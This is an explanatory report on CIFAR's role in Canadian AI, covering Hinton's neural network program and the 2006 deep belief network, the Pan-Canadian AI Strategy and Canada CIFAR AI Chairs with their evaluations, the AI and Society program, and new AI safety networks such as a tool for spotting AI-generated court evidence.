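# CIFAR and Artificial Intelligence: Neural Network Research, the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, AI and Society, and AI Safety Grants

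## What CIFAR is and how it supported neural network research

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) is a research charity in Toronto. According to the timeline in CIFAR's *It’s only impossible until it’s not*, it was the idea of John Leyerle, then dean of graduate studies at the University of Toronto, opened on 1 July 1982, and used the initials CIAR until 2006. CIFAR brings together researchers from several disciplines and countries to work on a question for five years at a time. It pays for their meetings and gives them some research money. CIFAR has no laboratories, and the researchers keep working at their own universities. Most programs are renewed at least once, according to Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams*. CIFAR's AI work includes a long-running program on neural networks, the research and talent part of Canada's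 national AI strategy, a program on AI's effects on society, and grants for AI safety research.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) is the federal department that pays for much of this work. ISED (2022) evaluated that funding and put CIFAR's average annual revenue from 2016 to 2021 at $31.7 million (all sums are in Canadian dollars unless marked). About 55% came from the federal government, with 35% for the AI strategy and 20% for CIFAR's other work. Provinces supplied 17% and private donors 18%. Canada's three federal granting councils had $3.6 billion between them in 2020–21, roughly a hundred times CIFAR's revenue, and they pay for salaries and equipment, which CIFAR mostly does not. Of the 58 CIFAR program members at Canadian institutions who answered ISED's survey, 51 also held council money. CIFAR is therefore rarely a researcher's only funder, which makes it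 harder to tell what its money caused.

ISED funds CIFAR under two agreements, one for its core programs and one for the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, which began in 2017. CIFAR passed 93% of the money from the second agreement to Mila in Montreal, Amii in Edmonton and Toronto's Vector Institute, the country's three national AI institutes. The federal government created the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) separately in November 2024, and CIFAR independently runs part of CAISI's research. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. AI alignment, a branch of AI safety, is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

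Most of these systems are neural networks. A neural network consists of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, joined by connections whose strengths, called weights, can be adjusted. Training adjusts the weights, example after example, until the network does its task better. Deep learning uses networks with several layers. Raw values such as the brightness of pixels enter at the first layer, and each "hidden" layer between the first and the last adds a level of abstraction, as CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains* explains. In the 1980s most AI researchers doubted that this approach would succeed.

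### The first program and Hinton's move to Toronto

CIFAR's first program, Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Society, began in 1983. Its first senior fellow was a neurologist, William Tatton, and over the next decade its members worked on computer vision and on knowledge representation, the problem of putting facts into a form that a program can reason with. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, joined CIFAR in 1987. Hinton (2015), in *Curriculum Vitae*, lists a post at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh until June 1987 and a CIFAR fellowship from that year. CIFAR's announcement of the Nobel, by Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, gives the same year for his joining. The CIFAR timeline incorrectly lists him in the first cohort, four years earlier.

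Hinton told CIFAR that the fellowship was part of the reason he came to Canada, and that it let him pursue his research alongside his teaching at the University of Toronto. His list of grants gives no amount for the fellowship, but it shows $108,000 over three years from the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC), one of the three granting councils, plus $36,157 for equipment. The fellowship ended in 1998, the year he left for London. He returned to Toronto in October 2001.

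### Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception

The second program grew out of two workshops, in July 2002 and December 2003, and a CIFAR grant of $10,000 to write a proposal. Hinton wrote the proposal with Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, David Fleet and others. They proposed to find out how the brain learns to interpret what it sees, and to build machines that learn in a similar way. CIFAR approved the program in 2004 as Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, and Hinton directed it for ten years. Early members included Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Seung, Max Welling and Ruslan Salakhutdinov. The program is now called Learning in Machines and Brains. CIFAR last renewed it in 2025, and Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania and Timothy Lillicrap of Google DeepMind direct it.

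Hinton records that the program received $2.5 million for its first five years and the same again when it was renewed in 2009. This was $500,000 a year for a network spread across Canada and several other countries. Spending later rose to $796,000 in 2016 and a peak of $1.25 million in 2019, according to ISED, which puts the total at about $5.5 million over the six fiscal years to 2021 (the last only nine months long). Even then, the program accounted for about 7% of CIFAR's spending on research programs.

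Much of the program's activity was meetings. Hinton's curriculum vitae lists seventeen CIFAR workshops and seven five-day summer schools between 2004 and April 2012. Some of the workshops were about brains ("Cortical learning mechanisms", "Inhibitory Interneurons"), some were about algorithms, and one, in May 2011, was about using graphics chips for machine learning. The first summer school, in 2005, had 28 places. By 2020 its successor had 1,200 applicants from 75 countries for 300 places, and Sandusky counts more than 2,700 alumni by 2024. The summer schools are the easiest of the program's results to trace to CIFAR's money, though the number of alumni is little evidence of what they would have done otherwise.

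### The deep belief network of 2006

Two years into the program, *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) described a way to train a network with several hidden layers. The obstacle was working out which hidden units were responsible for a given image. In the paper's example, a house suddenly jumps. An earthquake or a truck hitting the house could explain the jump, and each has odds of about $e^{-10}$. The two causes are independent beforehand, but once the house has jumped, learning that there was an earthquake makes the truck very unlikely, because the odds of both happening are only $e^{-20}$. In a network with hundreds of hidden units per layer, every unit can "explain away" others this way, which makes the exact calculation infeasible.

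The way around it was to train one pair of layers at a time. Each pair forms a restricted Boltzmann machine: a layer of visible units (at first, the pixels) and a layer of hidden units, with connections between the layers and none within them. Given the pixels, the hidden units are then independent of one another. A unit $i$ switches on with probability

$$p(s_i = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-b_i - \sum_j s_j w_{ij}\right)}$$

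where $b_i$ is the unit's own bias, $s_j$ is 1 or 0 according to whether unit $j$ in the other layer is on, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight between them. Training then goes as follows.

1. Show the machine an image, let the hidden units switch on or off, and record how often each pixel and each hidden unit are on together.
2. Let the hidden units reconstruct the image, update the hidden units from the reconstruction, and record the same thing again.
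3. Change each weight in proportion to the difference between the two records, so that the machine's reconstructions come to resemble real images.
4. After many passes, freeze these weights, treat the activity of the hidden layer as a new set of data, and train the next pair of layers on it.
5. When all the layers have weights, adjust them together in a slower round of fine-tuning.

Contrastive divergence is a shortcut that stops after a few reconstructions, whereas the exact method would run until the machine settles. The paper proves that, with the exact method, adding a layer never lowers a certain bound on the probability the network assigns to the training data. That guarantee doesn't hold with the shortcut, but Hinton and his co-authors used contrastive divergence because it was much faster and worked well.

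They tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The network had hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units and about 1.7 million weights. Layer-by-layer training took a few hours per layer on a single 3 GHz processor and gave an error rate of 2.49%. Fine-tuning and using the full training set lowered the rate to 1.25%, or 125 misclassified test images. The whole process took about a week.

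| Method | What it knew about the images | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Deep belief network | Nothing about which pixels are neighbours | 1.25% |
| Support vector machine | Nothing about which pixels are neighbours | 1.4% |
| Best ordinary network | Nothing about which pixels are neighbours | 1.51% |
| Convolutional network | Layout of the image | 0.95% |
| Convolutional network with distorted extra examples | Layout of the image | 0.4% |

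The best competing method under the same rules was the support vector machine, which separates classes by finding the widest gap between them. The new network misclassified about fifteen fewer images in ten thousand. Over six more weeks of training, its error varied between 1.12% and 1.31%, a wider range than its lead, but even the highest figure was below the support vector machine's 1.4%. Networks trained by backpropagation, the older method of passing errors back through the layers, did better still when they could use the layout of the image. The narrow lead on digits mattered less than the demonstration that a deep network could get good starting weights quickly, one layer at a time and mostly without labels.

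CIFAR's name also spread through CIFAR-10, a 2009 dataset of 60,000 colour photographs. Hinton and his Toronto students Alex Krizhevsky and Vinod Nair assembled it from a larger collection of tiny pictures taken from the web. Each photograph belongs to one of ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. The dataset became one of the most widely used in machine learning.

### Did CIFAR make deep learning possible?

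The usual evidence that CIFAR helped revive neural network research comes from a review article. *Deep learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015) credits researchers whom CIFAR had brought together with reviving interest in deep networks around 2006. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton all belonged to the CIFAR program, and Hinton had directed it, so they were writing about their own group and the organization that supported it. Their claim is also fairly modest, since it credits CIFAR only with bringing the researchers together.

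Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led a competing neural network laboratory in Switzerland, objected even to that. In his *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, he wrote that the three were referring only to their own labs. Other researchers had used one type of deep network for decades, he wrote, and Sven Behnke had published closely related work in 2003 with funding from other sources. Behnke's network learned to reconstruct damaged images and formed more abstract representations in its deeper layers. Schmidhuber also had a stake in the dispute, but the 2003 publication is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress in the field had to wait for CIFAR.

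ISED's evaluation is weak evidence on this point, although a government evaluation ought to be more neutral. The program was one of its five case studies, but those studies drew on only three interviews, all with managers of the AI institutes, so the study of the neural network program relied on documents and administrative data. The evaluation's statement that the program led the development of a deep learning architecture comes from a CIFAR strategic plan. ISED also warned that many people it interviewed for the wider evaluation ran the programs or benefited from them.

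ISED's survey is more useful because it recorded what members of CIFAR's research programs thought would have happened without the money. Of 160 who answered, 38 (24%) said the research would not have taken place. Another 100 of 163 said it might have, but with some loss of scope, quality or speed. The survey covered all of CIFAR's core programs from 2016 to 2021, well after the events in dispute, and the respondents had reason to answer favorably. Taken at face value, their answers still suggest that CIFAR more often improved or sped up research than made it possible.

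Hinton's record is further evidence of this. He published the 1986 *Nature* paper on backpropagation with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams while in Pittsburgh, a year before CIFAR first paid him. His funders in those years included the System Development Foundation, the US Office of Naval Research and the US National Science Foundation. Sandusky says scepticism was common and funds were scarce after Hinton's move to Canada, yet Hinton lists grants between 1987 and 1997 from NSERC, an Ontario research centre, Apple and DuPont. In 1998 the Gatsby Foundation awarded £10 million over ten years, for the period in which he founded its neuroscience unit in London. He published contrastive divergence, the shortcut on which the 2006 result depended, in 2002, two years before the new CIFAR program existed. While CIFAR was spending $500,000 a year on the whole network, Hinton received $200,000 a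 year from a Canada Research Chair alone.

LeCun and colleagues credit a 2012 paper by Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton with turning revived interest in neural networks into rapid adoption. Its network almost halved the error rate in recognizing objects. The network was convolutional, a design that LeCun had trained to read handwritten digits by 1989 and refined over the next decade. It learned by backpropagation, without the layer-by-layer training of 2006. Unlike earlier networks, it had ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs that researchers outside the CIFAR program had built, and graphics chips fast enough to train on it. CIFAR paid for neither, although its 2011 workshop on graphics chips suggests that the program helped members learn the technique early.

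"Made possible" is therefore too strong. The better case for CIFAR is that, when the subject was out of fashion, it paid for regular contact between groups in Toronto, Montreal, New York and elsewhere, and for a school for their students, which Hinton's other grants mostly did not. That probably brought deep learning forward, though nobody has measured by how much. Half a million dollars a year would have been cheap even for a modest gain. The Canadian government was persuaded enough to build on CIFAR's work. When the government and CIFAR were planning the national AI strategy in 2016, Hinton was among their advisers.

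## The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy and the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs

In the March 2017 federal budget, the government gave CIFAR $125 million for the strategy that came out of this planning. The money was meant to keep AI researchers in Canada, recruit more from abroad and connect the three institutes. The largest part went to the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, five-year research grants that CIFAR can renew. *CIFAR expands AI research chairs, announces new research programs* (Galang, 2019) reported that the chairs had a budget of $86.5 million and that there were 46 of them in April 2019. Some of the remaining money paid for CIFAR's work on AI's effects on society.

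The government has extended the strategy twice, and each time research has become a smaller part of it.

| Phase | Total | CIFAR's part | For the chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, from 2017 | $125 million | $125 million | $86.5 million |
| Second, 2021 to 2031 | $443.8 million | $208 million | about $160 million |
| "AI for All", June 2026 | $2.3 billion | no figure | no figure, but nearly 200 chairs |

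The second phase added funding for business use and technical standards. Besides CIFAR's $208 million, ISED's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists $60 million for the institutes to help companies, $40 million for computing and $8.6 million for standards. Another $125 million went to the Global Innovation Clusters, industry groups that co-finance projects with companies. CIFAR's funding covers ten years and the rest covers five. In late 2024 the government added $174 million, including $24 million for the institutes' commercial work.

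Other accounts give smaller sums for CIFAR because they count only the chairs, while the $208 million also covers CIFAR's own research, training and outreach programs. Amii's *Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* lists $160 million for the chairs, which leaves $48 million for those programs. *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors* (Hemmadi, 2026) lists $162.2 million. The extra $2.2 million is probably the government's own running costs, because ISED's five allocations total $441.6 million, which is $2.2 million less than the announced $443.8 million.

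### How a chair works

A chair is a research grant, and the professor who holds it remains a university employee. Each chair belongs to one of the three institutes, though the professor's university can be far from that institute. Sandra Zilles, for example, holds a chair through Amii in Edmonton and works at the University of Regina, in neighbouring Saskatchewan.

Researchers become candidates through the institutes. On its page about the chairs, CIFAR has directed interested researchers to Amii, Mila and Vector, and its May 2026 list puts Vector's two new chairs under the heading "Nominations". CIFAR uses peer review committees, according to ISED. CIFAR's current program page lists no criteria for selection or renewal and no count of rejected nominees.

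Hemmadi reports that the grant helps universities and institutes pay for faculty and their laboratories, and supports graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Professors have a good deal of freedom in spending it. When ISED asked chairs what they valued in the program, 85% named the flexibility to recruit researchers and students, the most common answer. CIFAR often renews a chair at the end of its term. In *Advancing AI research in Canada*, Brooks (2025) announced a round with two new chairs and ten returning ones.

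*Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent* (Davidson, 2026) names 42 professors at nine universities in the May 2026 round, 22 of them new and 20 renewed. (BetaKit's *Canada injects millions into AI research program amid “global war” for talent* reports 20 new and 22 renewed.) The $24 million averages about $571,000 per chair, or $114,000 a year over five years, but CIFAR did not publish individual awards. This average fits the budget for the whole phase, which is $160 million over ten years, or about $124,000 a year for each of the 129 chairs that existed in 2023–24.

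CIFAR seems to have spent more per chair in the first phase, when the program was smaller. Amii counted 100 researchers with chairs when the second phase began, so the first phase's $86.5 million works out to $865,000 each. The comparison is rough because the first budget may have covered other costs.

A grant of this size can pay for several students, but it can't match the salaries that AI companies offer. Elissa Strome, who directs the strategy at CIFAR, told Hemmadi that some leading researchers choose Canadian universities anyway, for the quality of life and the chance to join a network of colleagues. Recent recruits in the May round included Jocelyn Chen and Erin Grant, who came to the University of Alberta from New York University, and Russell Dinnage, a biologist who came from Florida International University. Amii received 32 of the 42 chairs and 20 of the 22 new ones, while Mila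 had only renewals. Cam Linke, Amii's chief executive, had said the previous summer that Amii was looking for people from outside computer science who could bring AI into their own fields.

### The end of the money and "AI for All"

The May round brought the number of chairs to 143 and used up the second-phase budget, five years before the phase was due to end. Anticipating this, CIFAR and the institutes had asked the government in July 2025 for $186 million to extend the chairs program to 2036. The request was part of a $434 million proposal that also covered commercial work, as Hemmadi (2026) reported in January. CIFAR and the institutes warned of a "global war for AI talent" and said that Canada would soon have no way to recruit more researchers. At the average award of May 2026, $186 million would pay for about 325 five-year terms.

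The government left the request out of its autumn 2025 budget and said that a new AI strategy would deal with it. Strome told Hemmadi in May 2026 that every existing chair had funding until at least March 2027, so there would be no gap if the government acted within the fiscal year. The government published the strategy two weeks later, on 4 June.

ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which the government calls "AI for All", commits to raising the number of chairs "from 130 to nearly 200" but gives no budget or deadline for the increase. The starting figure was out of date. University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* uses 143, which makes the increase about 57 chairs. Others, including Taproot Edmonton's *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy* (2026), report about 70, the difference between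 130 and 200. Strome had said in May that the program had reached "our absolute critical mass" with 143, so it isn't clear how the government arrived at 200.

The chairs are a small expense in either case. At the May average, 70 more five-year terms would cost $40 million, less than 2% of the $2.3 billion that Taproot Edmonton reports for the whole strategy. Funding all 200 chairs for five years would cost about $114 million. By comparison, the government promised the institutes $130 million for commercial programs, including one that places company founders with them. The government's main target is for 60% of Canadian businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12%.

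The strategy lists CIFAR among Canada's research institutes and otherwise mentions it only in the name of the chairs. It does not assign anyone to run the enlarged program. In *Statement on Canada’s National AI Strategy* (2026), CIFAR described itself as a "core partner" and as the hub that aligns the three institutes, and argued for long-term research funding.

CIFAR has continued to appoint chairs. In October, HEC Montréal's *Une chaire en IA Canada-CIFAR attribuée à Eva Portelance* (2026) announced that Portelance had received one of six new chairs, and UBC Computer Science's *Dr. Peter West named Canada CIFAR AI Chair* (2026) followed three days later. McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*, from November, also reports six new chairs, two of them at McGill: David Meger, who works on robots that learn, and AJung Moon, who works on making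 AI-powered robots safe. These notices probably describe a single round. If so, and if nobody has left, there are now about 149 chairs. CIFAR had spent its second-phase money by then, so the new appointments are presumably funded under "AI for All", which McGill names as the strategy behind the program.

### ISED's evaluation of the second phase

The fullest account of results is ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0*. Its title page is dated January 2025, which must be wrong, because the evaluation includes results for the full fiscal year that ended on 31 March 2025. The year may be a typo for 2026.

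ISED's evaluators combined documents and program data with five surveys, four case studies and 38 interviews. They sent one survey to 120 chairs, and 72 replied. They interviewed 15 chairs and scientific advisers, 14 executives or board members of the funded organizations, six ISED managers and three members of CIFAR's committee for the strategy. None of the surveys or interviews were aimed at researchers who had turned down a chair, failed to get one or left Canada.

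The number of chairs rose from 113 in 2021–22 to 129 in 2023–24, against a target of 135 by March 2026. Chairs supervised 310 students who graduated in 2023–24, almost twice the target of 160. Some of the other targets were easy, and meeting them shows little more than that the institutes were active. ISED wanted 150 active research teams at the institutes by 2026, and they had 175 in the first year. It wanted 550 peer-reviewed publications, and they produced at least 1,164 every year.

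The survey gives more direct evidence of the funding's effect. Of the chairs who replied, 61% had considered a research post abroad. This includes 40% who had considered only posts abroad and 21% who had considered posts both abroad and in Canada. Another 19% had considered no other position. These answers show that many chairs were mobile, and a program to keep researchers can only make a difference if some of them might leave. They don't show how many had offers, or how many would have left without a chair.

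Of the 72 chairs who replied to the survey, 42% said their research would not have occurred without CIFAR's financial support, and about half said its scope, quality or timing would have suffered. In the earlier survey of CIFAR's core programs, only 24% said the research would not have taken place. A higher figure is plausible for the chairs because they receive a substantial grant, while core members mostly receive meetings. Still, the 42% represents about 30 researchers, all with an interest in the program's renewal, and another 48 chairs did not reply.

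### Canada's place in the talent rankings

The most awkward figure in the evaluation comes from the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, which estimated that 10% of the world's most elite AI researchers (the top 0.5%) worked in Canada in 2019, second only to the United States. By 2022, Canada's share had fallen to 3% and it ranked sixth, even though the number of chairs was growing over that period.

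ISED's explanation is that Canada's research capacity grew while other countries' grew faster. That may account for part of the fall, but for Canada to have kept the same number of elite researchers, the worldwide group would have had to more than triple in three years. ISED gives no head counts, so it's impossible to tell how much of the drop came from growth elsewhere, departures, or random variation in a small group. The figures also stop in 2022, early in the second phase. They are poor evidence that the chairs failed, but they undercut claims that the program has secured Canada's position.

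CIFAR prefers another ranking, in which the chairs together are the third-highest-impact AI research cluster in the world. Strome told BetaKit that the ranking is based on CIFAR's own data. CIFAR's announcements don't explain what counts as a cluster or how it measured impact, and a group that CIFAR selected for excellence should score well on citations wherever its members live. ISED reports that Canada ranked second in the world for AI papers per person in 2024 but had slipped to third in Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy ranking, short of the strategy's target of second.

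### Research and commercial use

Critics mostly accept that the strategy worked for research but object that little else followed. In *Submission to the Consultation on Canada's Renewed AI Strategy*, the Dais, a Canadian policy institute, calls the strategy largely a success on its first aims but argues that Canada has since stalled in winning public trust, keeping talent, growing companies and getting businesses to use AI. The Dais found that just under 4% of Canadian firms used AI in 2021 and nearly 7% in 2023. According to the 2026 strategy, about 8% of small and medium-sized Canadian firms use AI, compared with 26% in Germany.

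Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, has defended the spending on research, telling BetaKit that commercialization and adoption are "downstream" and depend on strong research and talent. This is truer of a start-up built on new methods, which needs people who understand them, than of a furniture maker, which can buy its AI from any country. ISED cites a Statistics Canada finding that 78% of firms without AI see no benefit in it for what they sell, and more professors won't do much to change that. Adoption is therefore a poor argument either for or against the chairs.

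The loss of intellectual property is a better objection, and the institutes have made it themselves. In a July 2025 letter quoted in FIPA's *Experts warn Canada risks losing top researchers*, they warned that Canadian inventions and the talent behind them "frequently leave the country". ISED found that many firms sell their intellectual property or move abroad, and that American companies dominate the purchases. Among the chairs who answered its survey, 23% had obtained patents and 11% had licensed their intellectual property. About a fifth reported companies that grew out of their research, 18 in all.

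The problem is partly due to the scheme's design, because a chair can keep a professor in Canada but does not stop the professor's students from leaving. With 129 chairs and 310 graduates, each chair averages more than two graduates a year. ISED counts these graduates but does not report where they go. Galang cites an early estimate, by the Montreal company Element AI, that 45% of researchers left the country after their doctorates. The government has responded with the $130 million for commercial programs. Mila has also joined the investment firm Inovia Capital in a US$100 million fund for companies based on university research. Both efforts are too new to judge, but they at least address the stage at which people and ideas leave, which the chairs do not.

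ISED's evaluators also criticized the coordination between the parts of the strategy, which was mostly informal. Some people thought CIFAR was responsible for all of Canadian AI policy, although its mandate covers only research and talent. A $40 million project to give AI researchers more computing power ran one to two years late, partly because so many organizations had to agree. CIFAR also had to pay for international work on responsible AI out of its own budget. Interviewees defended the system, saying that several small organizations can specialize and share projects more evenly across the country. ISED recommended closer coordination, but "AI for All" did not make CIFAR or anyone else responsible for coordinating the institutes, clusters and computing projects.

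A last objection is that nearly everyone ISED heard from ran the program, advised it or received its money. ISED concedes that the strategy's effect is hard to separate from that of other federal AI programs, and it tried to address this by asking the people involved more detailed questions. The complaints about coordination came from the interviewees, so they were not simply flattering the program, but they can't say what would have happened to the researchers if CIFAR had chosen someone else. Comparing nominees who narrowly won a chair with those who narrowly missed one would give a better answer, and CIFAR presumably has the records to do this.

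### Safety researchers and Jeff Clune

CIFAR funds people more than topics, so the chairs support researchers with quite different views of where AI should go. The Vector researchers it renewed in May 2026 include a University of Toronto safety researcher, David Duvenaud, and Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia. Clune had recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company trying to develop AI that improves itself. According to Hemmadi, investors valued the company at US$4 billion in its first funding round. Self-improving AI is a central worry in safety research because a system that keeps redesigning itself could change faster than people can check it.

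Other chairs besides Clune also have industry affiliations. CIFAR lists Roger Grosse with Anthropic, Sanja Fidler with NVIDIA and Joelle Pineau with Cohere, alongside their universities. Yoshua Bengio, also a chair, founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Some chairs hold separate safety grants from CIFAR.

The stronger case for funding Clune is that the award helps keep him teaching and supervising in Vancouver, since an average of $114,000 a year would make no difference to a company worth billions. One argument against funding him is that he could probably manage without it. ISED's interviewees praised the five-year grants for letting researchers change direction quickly, and gave AI safety as an example. The grants also leave a chair free to work on self-improving AI.

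## The AI and Society program and the Solution Networks

CIFAR also used the strategy's first budget to start the AI and Society program in 2017. The program brings researchers, officials, lawyers and others together to discuss AI's ethical, legal, political and economic effects, and CIFAR publishes many of the discussions for policymakers. Its modest formal goals, as ISED lists them, were to help participants "better understand relevant emerging implications of AI" and to produce new insights about those implications.

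The program was small compared with the chairs program. CIFAR had received $66.1 million for the strategy by 2021 and kept 7% of it, about $4.6 million over four years, for administration, coordination and the AI and Society program combined. ISED gives no separate figure for AI and Society, but it can't have cost the strategy more than about $1.2 million a year. In that time CIFAR held 22 AI and Society events and published 21 reports, most of them about AI's effects on society.

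### Labs, reports and advice for policymakers

The AI Futures Policy Labs were workshops for "emerging" policy leaders, which CIFAR ran with the Brookfield Institute for Innovation + Entrepreneurship, a Canadian policy institute. *AI Futures Policy Lab* (Villeneuve, 2018) counts 63 participants in the first three labs, in Toronto, Edmonton and Vancouver. The total was 125 after labs in Ottawa and Montreal, according to *AI Futures Policy Labs engage policy leaders* (Davidson, 2019). Participants learned the basics of AI, worked through a case from outside their own field and then drafted policy proposals for it. The cases included an app that gives landlords a risk score for each prospective tenant and a system that does part of immigration officers' work in assessing applications.

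CIFAR held another lab in February 2020, with British Columbia's health ministry and 21 participants. According to its *AI Futures Policy Labs*, CIFAR closed the labs in April 2024 and said it would remove all the materials from its website, including a toolkit that other organizations could use to run their own labs.

CIFAR also published two editions of *Building an AI World*, a survey of national AI strategies. By the end of January 2020, 27 countries and the European Union had a strategy, and another 18 countries were writing one. Canada's strategy, the first, was less than three years old. In 2023 CIFAR began a series of policy briefs called AI Insights. Their subjects included regulation, the environmental costs of large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), and ways to train AI on data from several organizations without pooling the data.

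Since 2025, CIFAR and Mila have offered advice in person. Officials from any level of government can book a free session with a group of 12 experts, according to Mila's *AI Insights for Policymakers*. Sessions last 30 minutes to an hour. CIFAR's *AI Insights for Policymakers* describes rounds of sessions every four months in different cities. Officials can also bring a draft policy for "feasibility testing", in which the experts review it from a technical point of view.

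Nidhi Hegde, one of the first co-chairs, said the groups generally want to know how to use AI in their work or prepare for its effects on their jobs. She told Brooks (2025), in *New program provides expert AI advice for policymakers*, that some only want reassurance about their general direction, while a group working on children's online safety came with its own research and specific questions. Such advice is probably more useful than a general report when an official already has a decision to make.

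### The 2019 joint call

In April 2019 CIFAR announced eight workshops with two foreign funders, the French National Centre for Scientific Research and UK Research and Innovation. Each workshop would receive up to $50,000, for a total of $400,000 from the three funders, and had to produce a non-technical publication for policymakers and the public (Farrow, 2019, *Canada, France, UK launch research workshops exploring societal implications of Artificial Intelligence*).

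CIFAR had paid for workshops of 20 to 25 experts under an earlier call. For a group that size, $50,000 is $2,000 to $2,500 a person, which covers flights and hotels but leaves little for research.

The later list in CIFAR's *AI & Society Workshops* includes only six of the eight workshops. Farrow mentions a workshop on future conflicts in the Arctic, which is one of the two missing. CIFAR gives no reason, but the workshops were due to run until June 2020, so the pandemic may have stopped some of them.

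| Workshop | Place and date | Publications CIFAR lists |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and privacy in algorithms | London, June 2019 | None |
| Sustainability in the Digital Age | Montreal, September 2019 | Brief and research agenda |
| AI and the ethics of medicine | Coventry, September 2019 | Brief |
| Recommendation systems and culture | Paris, October 2019 | Brief |
| Cultural and ethical issues in AI | Paris, October 2019 | None |
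| Health care law and AI | Online, October 2020 and February 2021 | Report on the first part |

For the two workshops without a publication, either the organizers never delivered one or CIFAR didn't list it.

The Sustainability in the Digital Age workshop produced the most: a workshop brief, a video and a research agenda called Digital Disruptions for Sustainability. Amy Luers of Future Earth, an international network of sustainability researchers, led it with three others, including Sana Khareghani of the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence. Over three days, the group looked for areas where AI could help change how the world produces and consumes goods, and discussed the ethical problems of using it that way.

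Indigenous Protocol and AI, a workshop from the earlier call, met twice in Honolulu in 2019, for nine days in all. Jason Edward Lewis of Concordia University in Montreal co-led it. The group asked how Indigenous ways of maintaining relationships with people and other beings might apply to AI. It published a position paper for designers who want to start from Indigenous concerns.

Both groups delivered what CIFAR had paid for, but CIFAR lists no law, government policy or product that resulted from either group's work. The only outcome it lists for one workshop on children and AI is a *New York Times* article telling parents not to panic about phones.

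### Evidence of influence

ISED concluded in 2022 that the strategy had succeeded in spreading knowledge about responsible AI. For AI and Society, it relied on the number of events and reports, the opinions of interviewees, and a question asking participants whether an event had exposed them to new ideas. Between 84% and 89% said yes each year, based on 98 answers in 2018–19, 162 in 2019–20 and 25 in 2020–21. Exposure to new ideas is an easy standard to meet, since people can hear a new idea at almost any good meeting and never use it.

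At events for its core research programs, CIFAR asked a better question, whether people planned to use the new ideas in their work. Between 78% and 94% said yes, depending on the year. ISED reports no such figure for AI and Society.

ISED also concluded that CIFAR had contributed to changes in public policy. ISED's clearest examples, a law against genetic discrimination and a national quantum strategy, came from CIFAR's work in other fields. For AI, it cited a Canada–US round table in January 2020 and CIFAR's help with consultations by the government's Advisory Council on AI. It also counted 118 international policy consultations by the AI chairs, against a target of five. The count measures how often governments and others sought the chairs' advice, not whether they followed it.

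No one has measured the AI and Society program's effect on policy. It may well have had some, because officials took part in the labs and workshops, and good advice is often hard to identify in the final policy. Asking the 125 lab participants a few years later what they had used would have been an inexpensive way to find out.

### From discussion to tools

A Solution Network is a more practical kind of grant, in which CIFAR pays a small team from several disciplines to design, build and deploy a tool. CIFAR opened the first call in September 2020 with the International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian federal body that funds research in developing countries. The first network, announced in 2021, studied whether AI data platforms could improve economic opportunities for women farm workers in India.

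Under the original rules, CIFAR required each team to include at least one computer or data scientist, one expert in law, ethics or policy, and one member based where people would use the tool. The last requirement was a sensible safeguard against building a tool that people there didn't want. The grant ran for three years and paid up to $60,000 a year to each of two co-directors, $25,000 to each of up to four other members, and $60,000 for costs. A full team could receive $280,000 a year, or $840,000 in all, plus support for meetings.

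In November 2025 CIFAR announced two AI safety networks, each with $700,000 over two years (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks*). Each grant is larger than the entire budget for the 2019 joint call. CIFAR's part of the Canadian AI Safety Institute funds the networks, and IDRC shares the cost of one. Much of what CIFAR publishes under the AI and Society heading is now also about AI safety. The seven latest items in the *AI and Society* archive all cover safety research or grants for it.

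### A tool for the courts

One network, Safeguarding Courts from Synthetic AI Content, is making a free, open-source tool to help people in the justice system spot AI-generated or AI-altered evidence. The network's co-directors are Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto and Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer science professor at the University of Waterloo. The intended users range from judges and clerks to people who represent themselves. Few people in family or small claims court can afford to hire an expert witness to examine a suspicious video.

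In *An AI safety solution network is designing a framework*, Grossman describes two kinds of dispute to Wilbur (2026). Sometimes both sides agree that AI was involved, for example in enhancing a blurry video, but argue over whether the software is reliable. Courts can handle this with their rules for scientific evidence. The network's tool would help with the harder case, in which one side insists that a recording is real and the other denies that the event ever happened.

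The team is collecting genuine documents and images and pairing each with a closely matched fake. Models trained on these pairs have to learn the traces of forgery, since the subject matter is nearly the same in both. Users would get a confidence score and the reasons for it, such as odd shadows, odd clothing textures, or a time stamp that doesn't fit. The team also plans contests in which outsiders try to get forgeries past the tool.

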